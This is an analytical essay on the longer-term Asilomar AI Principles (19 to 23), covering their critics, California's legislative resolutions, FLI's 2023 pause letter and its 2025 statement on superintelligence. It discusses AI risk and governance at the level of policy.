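The same inference works in the other direction, since researchers did not agree that AI would ever match people either. Selman thought it equally incorrect to assume that superhuman AI would arrive or that it could not. Principle 19 covers only the second mistake. *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017) made the imbalance worse by explaining the principle as the view that "it's safer to assume that there are no upper limits". That is itself a strong assumption about upper limits, and the participants had not voted for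 it.

Everyone Conn interviewed for that article broadly accepted the principle. Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, pointed out that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined the present. Banavar did not want anyone to put artificial limits on how useful AI could become, and Rossi saw no limit to what people and AI could do together. This is an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a rule while disagreeing about the reasons for it.

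Weld accepted the rule but disliked what he saw as a hint that superhuman AI was close, which he said a number of people at the conference believed. He had a point, since people tend to assume that a warning refers to a real danger, though the text contains no dates and someone who expected AGI in 300 years could sign it. He worried about lost jobs, and he worried more about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill Americans than about a system deciding to do so by itself. He did not object to the work of Bostrom and Russell and applauded support for AGI research, but he thought other problems were much more urgent.

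Yampolskiy, who borrowed his worst-case rule from cryptography, said that if people prepare for extremely capable AI and it never arrives, "we will still be in great shape". This is true only if little is lost by preparing. Let *p* be the chance that AI becomes extremely capable, *L* the loss that preparation would then prevent, and *C* the loss from preparing, including harm from other problems that people neglect in the meantime. Preparing is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than *C*. Yampolskiy treats *C* as close to zero, while Weld's complaint about distraction implies that it is large.

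The comparison with cryptography has another weakness. Cryptographers assume a strong attacker, but they also assume an upper limit on the attacker's capabilities, since nearly every cipher in use relies on the attacker being unable to solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. Yampolskiy also told Conn that people would lose all control over superintelligent systems, though he hoped that research might at least buy some time. If he is right about the loss of control, *L* may be small, because preparation would fail in the case it was meant for.

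In 2017 Weld listed chess and credit card fraud detection among the tasks that computers already did much better than people. By late 2026 AI had passed several limits that many people in 2017 would have thought safe to assume.

Principle 19 therefore looks like good advice. Conn's stronger version does not follow, because systems that improve quickly can still have limits.

This progress also makes it harder to put *p* near zero, but it does not determine how much attention to take from other problems. Brookings, an American think tank, later argued, much as Weld had, that more urgent harms should come first because researchers have limited resources. Faster progress weakens that argument by leaving less time to prepare, but resources are still limited.

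### Principles 20 and 21: how much care is enough

Principle 20 says that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on ...", so people should plan for it and manage it with "commensurate care and resources". The word "could" hedges the prediction, "advanced" is undefined, and the principle leaves open whether the change would be good or bad. Ermon and Kay Firth-Butterfield told Conn (2017), in *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History*, that AI would have profound effects well before it was advanced. Banavar strongly agreed with the principle because he expected people and AI working together to transform health, education and the environment. He considered autonomous AI "too far out". A sceptic about superintelligence could therefore accept Principle 20 by taking "advanced AI" to mean the next generation of ordinary software.

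Walsh thought it was hardly about AI. He said people could replace AI with any technology that changes society, such as the steam engine, the internet or fire, and that they had failed to plan well for several of these. Weld said the same about many of the principles, and added that singling out AI implied it was more worrying than biotechnology or pesticides.

Principle 20 calls for "commensurate" care but does not specify how much is enough. Selman and Yampolskiy both supported the principle. Selman thought some scientists should study the problem, though perhaps not everybody on Earth needed to be concerned. Yampolskiy said it was "impossible to over-prepare" for human-level AI, which leaves no upper limit on spending.

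Principle 21 uses the same word a little more precisely. It requires that efforts to plan for and reduce the risks of AI be "commensurate with their expected impact". In decision theory, the expected impact of a risk is its probability multiplied by the damage. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000.

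Somebody who believes the 1% figure should rank extinction from AI far above a different hazard that is certain to kill 100,000 people, while somebody who believes the one-in-a-million figure should rank it far below. Both would be following Principle 21 exactly, and it gives them no way to settle which probability is right. They also can't count past cases, as ProPublica could in Broward County, because AI has never caused human extinction.

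Lin worried about very small probabilities of very large disasters, such as 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. He told Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, that the large numbers in such calculations would "break the formula every time". Whether he is right depends on whose lives count. The last column below also includes 10 quadrillion future lives that extinction would prevent, a figure chosen only for illustration.

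| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive | Expected loss, with future lives included |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| One in 100 million (Lin) | 80 | 100 million |

Lin's remote risk is minor if only living people are counted, and the formula works. If future lives are included, the same risk outweighs the certain death of 100,000 people by a factor of a thousand. Principle 21 does not specify whether to count future lives. Lin also pointed out that "commensurate" might refer to the probability or to the level of damage alone, and each reading could lead to a different conclusion.

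Nate Soares, who headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with superintelligence, argued that attention should be proportional to how much good it will do, and some large risks are very hard to reduce. His objection holds even if everyone agrees on the numbers. Suppose a research programme would cut the 1% risk by one part in 100,000, which would save 800 expected lives, counting only the living. If the same money could halve the deaths from an ordinary hazard that kills 10,000 people, it would save 5,000. The money should then go to the smaller risk, although Principle 21 as written favours the larger one.

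Soares also thought the principle mentioned existential risk without giving the idea any content. In his proposed replacement, he wrote that machines able to learn and plan as well as people across many domains would pose "enormous global accident risks" if developers mishandled them. He called for extraordinary care and enough trust between research groups that nobody felt pressure to cut corners. This wording would have been clearer but much harder to get past a 90% threshold. A complete sceptic can accept the existing text, because a risk with zero probability has zero expected impact and therefore calls for no effort.

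Weld also endorsed Principle 21, but with some unease, because he again saw a hidden premise, this time that AI had a significant probability of posing an existential risk. He worried more about catastrophes short of extinction, which he thought narrow systems could cause. He thought the immediate danger depended less on a system's intelligence than on its autonomy and what it could affect. His example was Knight Capital, whose automated trading system lost $440 million in 45 minutes. That system was far less intelligent than AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program at the board game Go, which had never hurt anyone. If "catastrophic" includes failures of this kind, Principle 21 applies to systems already in use, and people working on AI ethics have their own reasons to support it.

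### Principle 22: systems that improve themselves

Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. It applies only if someone builds such a system, so a person who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible can accept it as a rule that will never apply. That person can also read it as covering something like computer worms, which are not intelligent but have been copying themselves between machines for decades.

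The requirement does not define "strict" or specify what the measures are, who imposes them or who checks them. Nor does it specify whether they apply before a developer builds the system, while it is running in a laboratory, or only after release. The scientists at the 1975 Asilomar meeting were far more specific, calling for sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria.

The phrase "designed to" in Principle 22 is also unclear. Suppose engineers build an AI system to write software and then use it to write much of its own successor. The system is helping to improve AI, but nobody designed it to improve itself. Principle 22 does not apply to this system on a narrow reading, but on a broad one it could apply to any laboratory that uses AI in its research.

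Even developers who want to comply may not know how. Schneider doubted that anyone could verify the safety of a superintelligent system that constantly rewrote its own code, since people might not understand the program to begin with. She considered off switches and methods for isolating such a system better than nothing. Principle 6 calls for verified safety only "where applicable and feasible", and Havens thought this qualification would "kind of destroy the sentence". The qualification would excuse developers from verification where Schneider thought the danger was greatest.

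Principle 22 restricts self-improving AI without forbidding it, so people who build such systems can support it. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says that the technology is inevitable and will probably do much more good than harm, and that developers must work carefully to reduce the risks. Someone with those views could sincerely endorse Principle 22, and so could someone who hoped that strict measures would stop the work altogether. The wording left them little to argue about, and the Future of Life Institute did little afterwards to start a debate. It lists articles on 13 individual principles, but none on 22 or 23.

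### Principle 23: superintelligence for everyone

Under Principle 23, people should develop superintelligence only if it serves "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefits everyone, not a single country or company. Here too, someone who considers superintelligence impossible can agree without giving anything up. For those who think it possible, the principle rules out a project that serves only one company or army, but it allows people to build superintelligence for a good purpose.

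Several interviewees asked whose ideals the "widely shared ethical ideals" were. Lin expected everyone to answer that their own ethics was the best. Schneider explained that more detail would not help, because the more content people add to a set of ideals, the fewer people share it. Even "do not harm humans" is open to dispute. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total good, may accept sacrificing one person to save others, while a follower of Immanuel Kant would object unless the person consented.

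Havens suggested using established human rights criteria instead, because people can point to United Nations rules even when they disagree with them. This would have made Principle 23 more precise, and the same change to Principle 11 would have given the AI ethics agenda a firmer standard on discrimination. But it would not have addressed his other concern, that governments put their own citizens first. He said a government official reading the principle would still be responsible for New Jersey, the United States or Israel.

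The Future of Life Institute took a harder line in 2025, when it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Principle 23 includes neither condition.

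## What did critics object to?

### Too general to guide anyone

Paula Boddington, a philosopher at Oxford University, objected to this kind of document six months before the conference. FLI had given her project a grant to study what a code of ethics for AI could achieve. In *The Distinctiveness of AI Ethics, and Implications for Ethical Codes*, Boddington (2016) warned that hype about AI would tempt people to fill their codes with empty displays of virtue. One of her examples, the belief that "AI should be used for the benefit of the whole of humankind", closely resembles the end of Principle 23.

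Boddington also doubted that anyone could apply a call for "beneficial AI" directly, even if everybody agreed with it. Whether a system does good depends partly on the society around it, and researchers do not control that. Software that replaces a million clerks might be welcome in a country that shares out the savings and ruinous in one that does not. She advised working through particular settings. A robot on a hospital ward, for example, takes over duties from staff whose responsibilities already overlap and shift, so a useful code would deal with how the ward finds and corrects errors. After the Asilomar Principles came out, she called them "very vague and aspirational" in an interview with Lofthouse (2018), in *RAGE FOR AND AGAINST THE MACHINE*, and said she preferred the IEEE's more practical work on design.

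Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018), a research team at the Federation of German Scientists, went through the list principle by principle in *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that Principle 1 contrasts "undirected" with "beneficial" intelligence, although the two are not opposites, since something undirected can be useful and something tightly directed can do harm. Principle 5 is that development teams should not cut corners on safety standards, but Bartosch and colleagues could find no such standards. Principle 4 calls for trust and openness among researchers, but most of them work for employers that reward openness only when it suits them. A researcher who put that principle ahead of company profits or state secrets could lose their job or go to prison.

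FLI's organisers presented the list as a set of aspirational goals rather than a rulebook, and Patrick Lin told Conn that the principles were "top level" statements that still needed clarifying. Boddington's project concedes on its University of Oxford website that general codes can serve as benchmarks, though it expects them to have little effect on people who choose to ignore them.

A benchmark is useful only if people can tell when somebody has missed it, and this is much easier with some of the principles than with others. Northpointe's secret calculations seem to conflict with Principle 8, which calls for auditable explanations when AI is used in court decisions. But nobody could show that a company had broken Principle 20, which calls for care "commensurate" with a change of unknown size. Lin's defence also depends on somebody doing the clarifying, as the National Institutes of Health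 did after 1975, but FLI had not arranged for a second draft.

### A closed meeting

According to the University of Oxford's *Events and News*, Boddington's project had no representative at the conference and could not contribute. FLI was funding the team to study codes of ethics, but wrote its own code without the team's input.

Critics had complained about closed doors at the first Asilomar meeting, in 1975, too. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, points out that the researchers who set the agenda were the people the guidelines would govern. Blue and Hogan take the title of their article from Ben Hurlbut, a historian of science who thinks the Asilomar model gets democracy wrong. In this view, the scientists' mistake was to ask only how to do the research safely, and not what it was for or whether the public wanted it.

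Some of the scientists later agreed, at least in part. In 2000 many of the original organisers returned to Asilomar to meet with philosophers, lawyers and government officials. By then, disputes over genetically modified food had shown that promises of containment did not settle people's ethical and commercial worries, and companies had large stakes in genetics. The participants concluded that the original model no longer suited new technologies and that future meetings needed a wider range of people. Paul Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists at publicly funded institutions should seek common cause with the public as early as possible, because he thought it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

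It was already late for AI in 2017 by Berg's test, since most of the big AI companies had people at the conference. Blue and Hogan conclude that wealthy people and companies with a financial interest in AI were setting the terms for governing it. They are right that the companies were there, but they overstate the case when they describe the programme as partly about ways to "circumvent regulation". The law session they quote was about how to update legal systems and treaties to "keep pace with AI", which sounds more like a call for new law. The guest list was also broader than at the 1975 conference, although prominent critics of biased algorithms were mostly missing.

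Bartosch and colleagues find a similar problem in Principle 3, which recommends "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers. They write that the two are not equals in a democracy, because the state sets objectives with a democratic mandate and can punish people who break the rules.

FLI's Anthony Aguirre told Gizmodo that the institute wanted to involve a very diverse set of people, but also to ground the process in the knowledge of developers "who really understand what systems are being developed". That is a good reason to invite developers. But while a microbiologist in 1975 knew better than a voter whether a weakened strain of *E. coli* could survive in the gut, an engineer at Google has no such advantage on whether people should control their data or how a country should share the wealth from AI. The 2017 list covers many more questions like these than the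 1975 guidelines did. That breadth made it appeal to both people concerned with AI ethics and people concerned with catastrophic risk, but it also weakened the case for letting experts write it.

The format is still in use despite these complaints. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026) came out of talks among more than 100 experts at Asilomar in April 2026, and the conference's secretariat adopted the text. Its narrower subject is closer to what Berg thought had worked in 1975. The secretariat calls it the first statement of an ongoing process.

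### Too much room for superintelligence

Blue and Hogan also object to the subject matter of the principles, and describe the Asilomar process as an "agenda-setting manoeuvre" for longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future from catastrophe should be a priority today. They write that scientists in 1975 discussed laboratory hazards they understood, while the 2017 participants speculated about future dangers nobody understood, although scholars and journalists had already documented surveillance, racism and environmental damage from systems in use. In their view, this speculation also benefits the companies by drawing attention away from what their products do now. Müller and Spielkamp of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch make a similar complaint about the AI debate in general in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, though they say they also take long-term risks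 seriously.

The text of the principles only partly supports this charge. Five of the 23 principles are listed under Longer-term Issues, compared with 13 under Ethics and Values. Principles 9, 10 and 17 share some of the longer-term vocabulary, and including them brings the longer-term total to eight, or 35%. The word "superintelligence" appears in one principle and "existential" in another.

The text contains even less longtermism. No principle mentions future generations, and the closest the document comes is the preamble's promise of opportunities "in the decades and centuries ahead". People can also fear extinction without being longtermists, since it would kill everyone now alive. Blue and Hogan also see longtermism in Principle 14, on benefiting as many people as possible, which they read as a goal of maximised self-interest. Bartosch and colleagues had raised the worry about self-interest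 six years earlier without mentioning longtermism. The connection between self-interest and longtermism is hard to see, because longtermists ask people to make sacrifices for strangers not yet born.

Readers may remember only the dramatic principles, though, so counting principles does not settle the matter. Gizmodo illustrated its report with a picture from *Westworld*, a television series about robots that turn on people, and described the list as a way to ensure that AI "doesn't destroy us". The article explained self-improving machines and retold the paperclip story. It did not mention courts, and it touched on privacy only in a passing reference to data rights. Yet Aguirre had told Gizmodo that no current system was going to "go rogue" and that people needed to know that.

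The article is the kind of evidence Blue and Hogan need to support their charge, although one article can't represent all the coverage. They are more convincing about the publicity the principles attracted than about the wording.

### Too little protection from superintelligence

The Federation of German Scientists traces its origins to 1957, when 18 scientists in Göttingen warned against nuclear armament. Its research team treated AI as a danger of similar size. Bartosch and colleagues call the Asilomar Principles "an excellent starting point" for discussion and share FLI's belief that AGI, which they call strong AI, will probably arrive. They expect it to emerge gradually in places with plenty of data and money, whose owners may not publish their results. They think that at some unknown point it would improve itself faster than people could follow and become impossible to correct.

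Such a system could do harm without being hostile. The team adapts an example from Stephen Hawking in which careful engineers build a dam. They move the birds and mammals to safety and compensate the residents generously, but overlook the 50,000 ant colonies that drown in the reservoir.

If people cannot correct AGI after some unknown date, they must finish protecting themselves before then. The team therefore finds the principles inconsistent with "the logic of successful hazard prevention". The team relies on the precautionary principle in European Union law, which allows authorities to act against a possible serious harm before scientists have established how likely it is.

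The team applies this standard to each of the longer-term principles. Principle 21 requires efforts to reduce risks, but the team points out that efforts can fail. Principle 20 calls for careful management of a profound change in the history of life, and the team asks whether it is permissible to accept such a change at all. It approves of the wording of Principle 22 but objects that the principle would let work on self-improving AI continue under strict controls and doesn't mention a ban. On Principle 23, it asks why people should want superintelligence. It also distrusts the phrase "widely shared ethical ideals", because being rich is a widespread ideal and each side of the abortion debate has more than a billion supporters.

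The team's reading of Principle 19 is less fair. They treat its warning against assuming upper limits on AI capabilities as a way to avoid drawing red lines. But the principle is about what AI will be able to do, not what people should allow, and someone who expects those capabilities to have no natural limit has more reason to want legal limits.

Bartosch and colleagues also turn FLI's 90% rule around. Under a precautionary rule, they argue, a technology would need 90% support before anyone could develop or use it. One member of the team, Rehbein, in *Die „Asilomar AI Principles“ zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*, applies the idea to autonomous weapons. Suppose that everybody wants either to forbid a technology or to allow it:

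| Share who want to forbid it | If a ban needs 90% support | If permission needs 90% support |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Allowed | Allowed |
| 40% | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 60% | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 95% | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Rehbein is right that FLI's rule was not neutral, because the choice of rule decides the result on any subject that divides people. But the comparison overstates the survey's power. A proposal that fell short of 90% dropped off a voluntary list, which did not legalize anything. The reversed rule also has a drawback, because 11 people in 100 could block a cancer test that the other 89 wanted.

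In a footnote, the team more carefully limits the duty to avert danger immediately to catastrophic risks that are "not negligible". This replaces the expected-impact calculation behind Principle 21 with a threshold, but people who disagree about the probability of extinction would also disagree about whether the risk meets that threshold.

The team recommends binding laws that extend the precautionary principle to new technology. These would make risk assessments compulsory and allow prohibitions or moratoria. Companies could launch products only after adequate safety assessments, including extensive testing in realistic conditions. Because international law takes decades to develop, the team wants work to begin immediately.

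Some of its other demands are hard to reconcile with its own analysis. It calls for AI that cannot harm a person "under any conceivable circumstances", but it also says that nobody can reconstruct the behaviour of systems such as AlphaGo from their algorithms. If so, nobody could check such a guarantee. It also calls for state-controlled archives to make source code publicly accessible, while acknowledging that disclosing algorithms makes misuse easier.

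The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could answer that a ban had little chance of winning 90% support at a conference full of people who build AI, and that a mild text signed by Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun achieved more than a strict one would have without them. The German team concedes that somebody might ignore a ban to gain power. It points out that states have given up technologies before, such as chemical weapons and CFC refrigerants, but adds that they usually did so only after the harm had occurred, which makes these cases an awkward precedent for a danger that nobody could correct afterwards. FLI has since moved towards these critics, and its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions are met is close to what they wanted in 2018.

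### Gaps in particular principles

Bill Hibbard, who writes on the safety and ethics of AI, attended FLI's 2015 Puerto Rico conference but refused to sign the principles. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) objects that the list requires transparency only when a system has done harm (Principle 7) or when a court uses one (Principle 8). He wanted everyone to know the purpose of every advanced AI system and how it works. He had argued for this in a 2016 article with David Hanson and Ben Goertzel, and he says they could have made the case at Asilomar if FLI had invited any of them.

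Hibbard argued that people may not notice what an advanced system does to them. Many internet companies already offered free services and charged clients for placing persuasive messages in them. He expected this business to continue when talking machines became people's constant companions and taught children to speak. Their owners could then shift users' opinions without anyone noticing. Principle 7 would not help, because nobody would know there was a harm to investigate.

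An obvious worry is that publication would teach criminals to build dangerous AI. Hibbard replies that data matters more than algorithms, and that governments could detect secret projects by their heavy use of processors and electricity. He adds that respectable companies also need watching, and cites Volkswagen, which hid its emissions cheating in trade-secret software.

The reply about data is weaker than it looks because a trained AI model already contains what its developers extracted from the data. Publishing the whole system would therefore give a criminal much more than an algorithm. Publishing only its purpose would be safer, and the public might also learn more from it if the German team is right that algorithms reveal little. However, a dishonest company could lie about the purpose.

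Hibbard's proposal would have served both agendas. Paul Zilly could have used it to learn how COMPAS had scored him, and the public to learn that a laboratory was trying to build a superintelligence.

A narrower objection concerns Principle 12, which gives people control over "the data they generate". Bartosch and colleagues object that this leaves out data that others collect about people, for instance with surveillance cameras, and whatever an AI system infers by combining records. They think these make up by far the larger part. With COMPAS, a defendant's answers to the questionnaire are arguably data that the defendant generated, but Northpointe's software derived the risk score from them, and the judge received the score. Hibbard adds that control over data means little unless people also know what the systems using it are for.

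Some signatories read the principle as granting much more than its wording does. Guruduth Banavar of IBM told the Future of Life Institute that AI builds a persona for each individual, including personality traits and emotional make-up, and that he wanted to control how it did so. The German team would have written the wider right into the text, with access to all personal data about oneself, prior consent to its collection and linking, and a right to have it deleted. The team would allow exceptions for overriding legal reasons, and mentions former employees of the East German secret police who sued unsuccessfully to have their data erased.

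Rehbein also criticises Principle 13, under which AI must not "unreasonably" curtail people's liberty, because it implies that AI may curtail liberty reasonably. He thinks only courts should restrict freedoms, and only under strict conditions. Human rights law also permits proportionate limits on many freedoms, but Principle 13 does not specify who judges what is reasonable, so a company might decide for itself.

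Principle 18 opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons but not the weapons themselves. A country with no rival could therefore deploy them and still comply. Rehbein concludes that the signatories apparently had nothing against such weapons, and he blames the 90% rule for the lack of a ban. The rule may well explain the omission, but without the rejected drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone proposed a ban.

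His conclusion about the signatories is unfair to many of them. Toby Walsh had campaigned against these weapons, and Hibbard had signed the researchers' open letter against them, which FLI published in 2015. FLI's own position was stricter than the principle it published. Bartosch and colleagues acknowledge that FLI showed a film about the dangers during United Nations talks in November 2017. It was still campaigning in September 2026, when it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and United Nations officials called for negotiations on a binding treaty.

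### Complaints from opposite sides

FLI could not have satisfied both the German team and Blue and Hogan by adding or dropping principles. Dropping the five longer-term principles would have removed Principle 22, the only one of them whose wording the German team approved. Adding red lines against AGI would have confirmed Blue and Hogan's suspicion that the whole exercise was about the distant future.

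The longer-term principles arguably gave catastrophic risk too much publicity and did too little to protect against it. They helped to put killer machines in the news but did not oblige any laboratory to change its plans. Critics on both sides could therefore be right, although FLI's defenders might take the opposing criticisms as a sign that the text had the balance about right.

The two groups of critics differ on superintelligence, but both want democratic control and don't trust the industry to govern itself. Bartosch and colleagues cite ProPublica's findings on race and lean towards a general ban on AI in court proceedings, which goes much further than Principle 8. Blue and Hogan want stronger regulation to halt harmful uses of AI. FLI could have partly addressed their objections without first deciding how much space superintelligence deserved, for example by opening the drafts to public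 comment and asking legislators to make the most specific principles binding.

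## What were the principles used for, and did companies follow them?

The first legislators to take up the Asilomar Principles, in California in 2018, endorsed all 23 and made none of them binding.

### California's resolutions

California Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215) in April 2018. He told Techwire, a news site on government technology, that AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area", and mentioned that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles. In the resolution, the Legislature supports the principles as "guiding values" for developing AI and for public policy about it. Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 of the Legislature's 120 members as sponsors. The Assembly adopted the resolution in June, and the Senate adopted it on 30 August by 39 votes to 0.

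A concurrent resolution records the opinion of both houses. It does not go to the governor or create law, so no company had to change anything and no defendant could use it to enforce Principle 8 in court. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations", but still called the vote historic. In the same announcement, Kiley hoped the endorsement would reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI, while Jessica Cussins of FLI wanted new norms to counteract "dangerous race dynamics".

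FLI took the principles to other states too. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre presented a selection of them to lawmakers in Vermont in 2021.

In June 2023, California Assembly member Josh Hoover introduced ACR 96, which was almost the same as the state's earlier resolution but had a newer count of signatories. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023) justifies the new resolution by arguing that the principles were as relevant as in 2017, even though six years amounted to "several lifetimes" in technology. The analysis notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had just signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but concedes that ACR 96 "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" in that statement. The concession is strange because Principle 21, printed on the previous page of the analysis, refers to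 "catastrophic or existential risks".

The committee instead suggested that legislators consult the principles on facial recognition, licence plate readers, social media feeds and automated decisions. Hoover and the committee both treated the principles as an AI ethics document. Hoover counted fairness among them, and the committee said they encouraged AI that benefits the environment, but the list covers neither.

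Nobody registered support for or opposition to ACR 96. The committee approved it by 10 votes to 0 and put it on the consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial measures, and the Assembly adopted it by 74 to 0 on 14 August. The Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee on 23 August, and it went no further. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) gives its status as "Failed". AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as enacted, but the bill's history contains no Senate vote.

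Another resolution, SCR 17, completed its passage on the day ACR 96 reached the Judiciary Committee. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SCR 17* (2023), the resolution was based on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose five principles include protection from algorithmic discrimination. It went slightly further than ACR 96 by committing the Legislature to examine and implement the principles in its own laws and policies. SCR 17 had a head start of more than four months, so its success does not prove that senators preferred it. But the list California endorsed in 2023 included a principle on discrimination, which the Asilomar list lacked, and included nothing on superintelligence.

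### The pause letter

FLI itself cited the principles in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI wrote that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. It quoted Principle 20, on planning for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and added that this level of planning "is not happening".

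Principle 20 had been one of the mildest items on the list, but FLI now said the laboratories had failed to meet it. The word "commensurate" doesn't specify a six-month pause or a threshold at GPT-4, so a supporter as optimistic about AI as Guruduth Banavar of IBM could reject the pause without contradicting himself.

The letter supplied some of the detail that the principles lacked. It called for laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety protocols during the pause, and for outside experts to audit those protocols. Systems that followed them were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI was in effect asking the laboratories to write the standards that Bartosch and colleagues had found missing from Principle 5.

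The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a precedent for the pause on AI development that its open letter called for. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the biologists had stopped their own experiments, while FLI wanted competing companies to stop theirs. The letter drew 31,810 signatures, more than five times as many as the principles, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that a few early signatures were fake, including that of Yann LeCun, who had signed the principles in 2017.

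In May 2023 California legislators turned the letter into a resolution, AJR 6, which urged the federal government to impose the moratorium and repeated most of FLI's text, including the quotation from Principle 20. CalMatters (2023) records that AJR 6 went to the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee on 11 May, and records no vote after that. Two months later, however, the same committee unanimously approved ACR 96, which endorsed Principle 20 and included it in full.

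Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whom FLI had cited. The letter's first footnote lists *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, as support for the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied on 31 March. They agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, and pointed out that they had proposed the same measures themselves. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. They also called FLI a longtermist organisation and said they were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed the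 letter (quoted in Axbom, 2023).

DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that the harms of AI are already here and result from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and that regulators should therefore concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell also told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She added that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

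Mitchell was right about the threshold, since FLI gave no way to measure it. The four also had good reason to object to the footnote, which cited their work to support a description of AI that they rejected. The charge of ignoring present harms is less fair to the letter as a whole, since FLI asked about propaganda and lost jobs and called for audits, watermarks and liability for harm caused by AI.

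The two sides agreed on several rules but not on the reasons for them. At Asilomar, people who disagreed in this way had signed anyway. Bender and her colleagues refused because they thought FLI's reasons were themselves harmful, as it was wrong to blame "powerful digital minds" for what companies do. FLI had made such a refusal more likely by taking its only Asilomar quotation from the longer-term part of the list.

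### From permission to prohibition

FLI's next big campaign went beyond anything in the 2017 text. In the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. Principle 23 has conditions too, but different ones:

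| | Principle 23 (2017) | Statement on Superintelligence (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Must serve widely shared ethical ideals | No condition |
| Who benefits | All humanity, not one state or organisation | No condition |
| Safety | No condition | Broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably |
| Consent | No condition | Strong public buy-in |

Both "only if" and "prohibited until" rule out superintelligence while a condition is unmet, but in practice they differ in who decides whether it has been met. Under "only if", a company can judge for itself whether its project serves humanity, and few companies would conclude that theirs did not. "Prohibited until" requires scientific consensus and public support, which a company cannot produce by itself.

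Principle 23 and the 2025 statement set different conditions for building superintelligence, so a project could meet one and violate the other. An international project that shared its benefits widely could satisfy Principle 23, but it would violate the 2025 statement if most scientists considered it unsafe. The reverse would be true of a company that built superintelligence for its shareholders with the approval of scientists and voters. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed both texts without contradicting themselves.

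*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's press release, includes differing descriptions of the demand from its supporters. Russell denies that it is a ban "in the usual sense" and calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark says that experts want to ban superintelligence and that 95% of Americans do not want a race to it. His 95% seems to come from an FLI poll in which 5% supported the existing, unregulated development of AI, so it would include anyone who was undecided. A better figure is the 64% who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That is a clear majority, but well below the 90% agreement that FLI required for each principle in 2017.

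### What leaders signed and what companies promised

FLI was careful in 2018 to attribute endorsement of the principles to research leaders "at" DeepMind, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI, not to the companies. The distinction matters even more for Anthropic and xAI, which did not exist in 2017 and so could not have promised anything at Asilomar. Dario Amodei signed while he worked at OpenAI, four years before he co-founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk signed six years before he founded xAI.

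People also signed the 2023 extinction statement as individuals. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists Amodei and three of his Anthropic colleagues among the signatories. A company makes its own promise when it publishes a policy for its conduct, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of more capable models to safety measures.

| Text | Who stood behind it | What it asked for |
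|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principles, 2017 | Individuals, including Amodei, Musk, Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever | Cooperation on safety; strict controls on self-improving AI |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Individuals, including the heads of three leading laboratories | That the world treat the risk as a priority |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, before February 2026 | Anthropic | That Anthropic pause on its own in some circumstances |
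| Responsible Scaling Policy, since February 2026 | Anthropic | That Anthropic be transparent and match its rivals' safety efforts |

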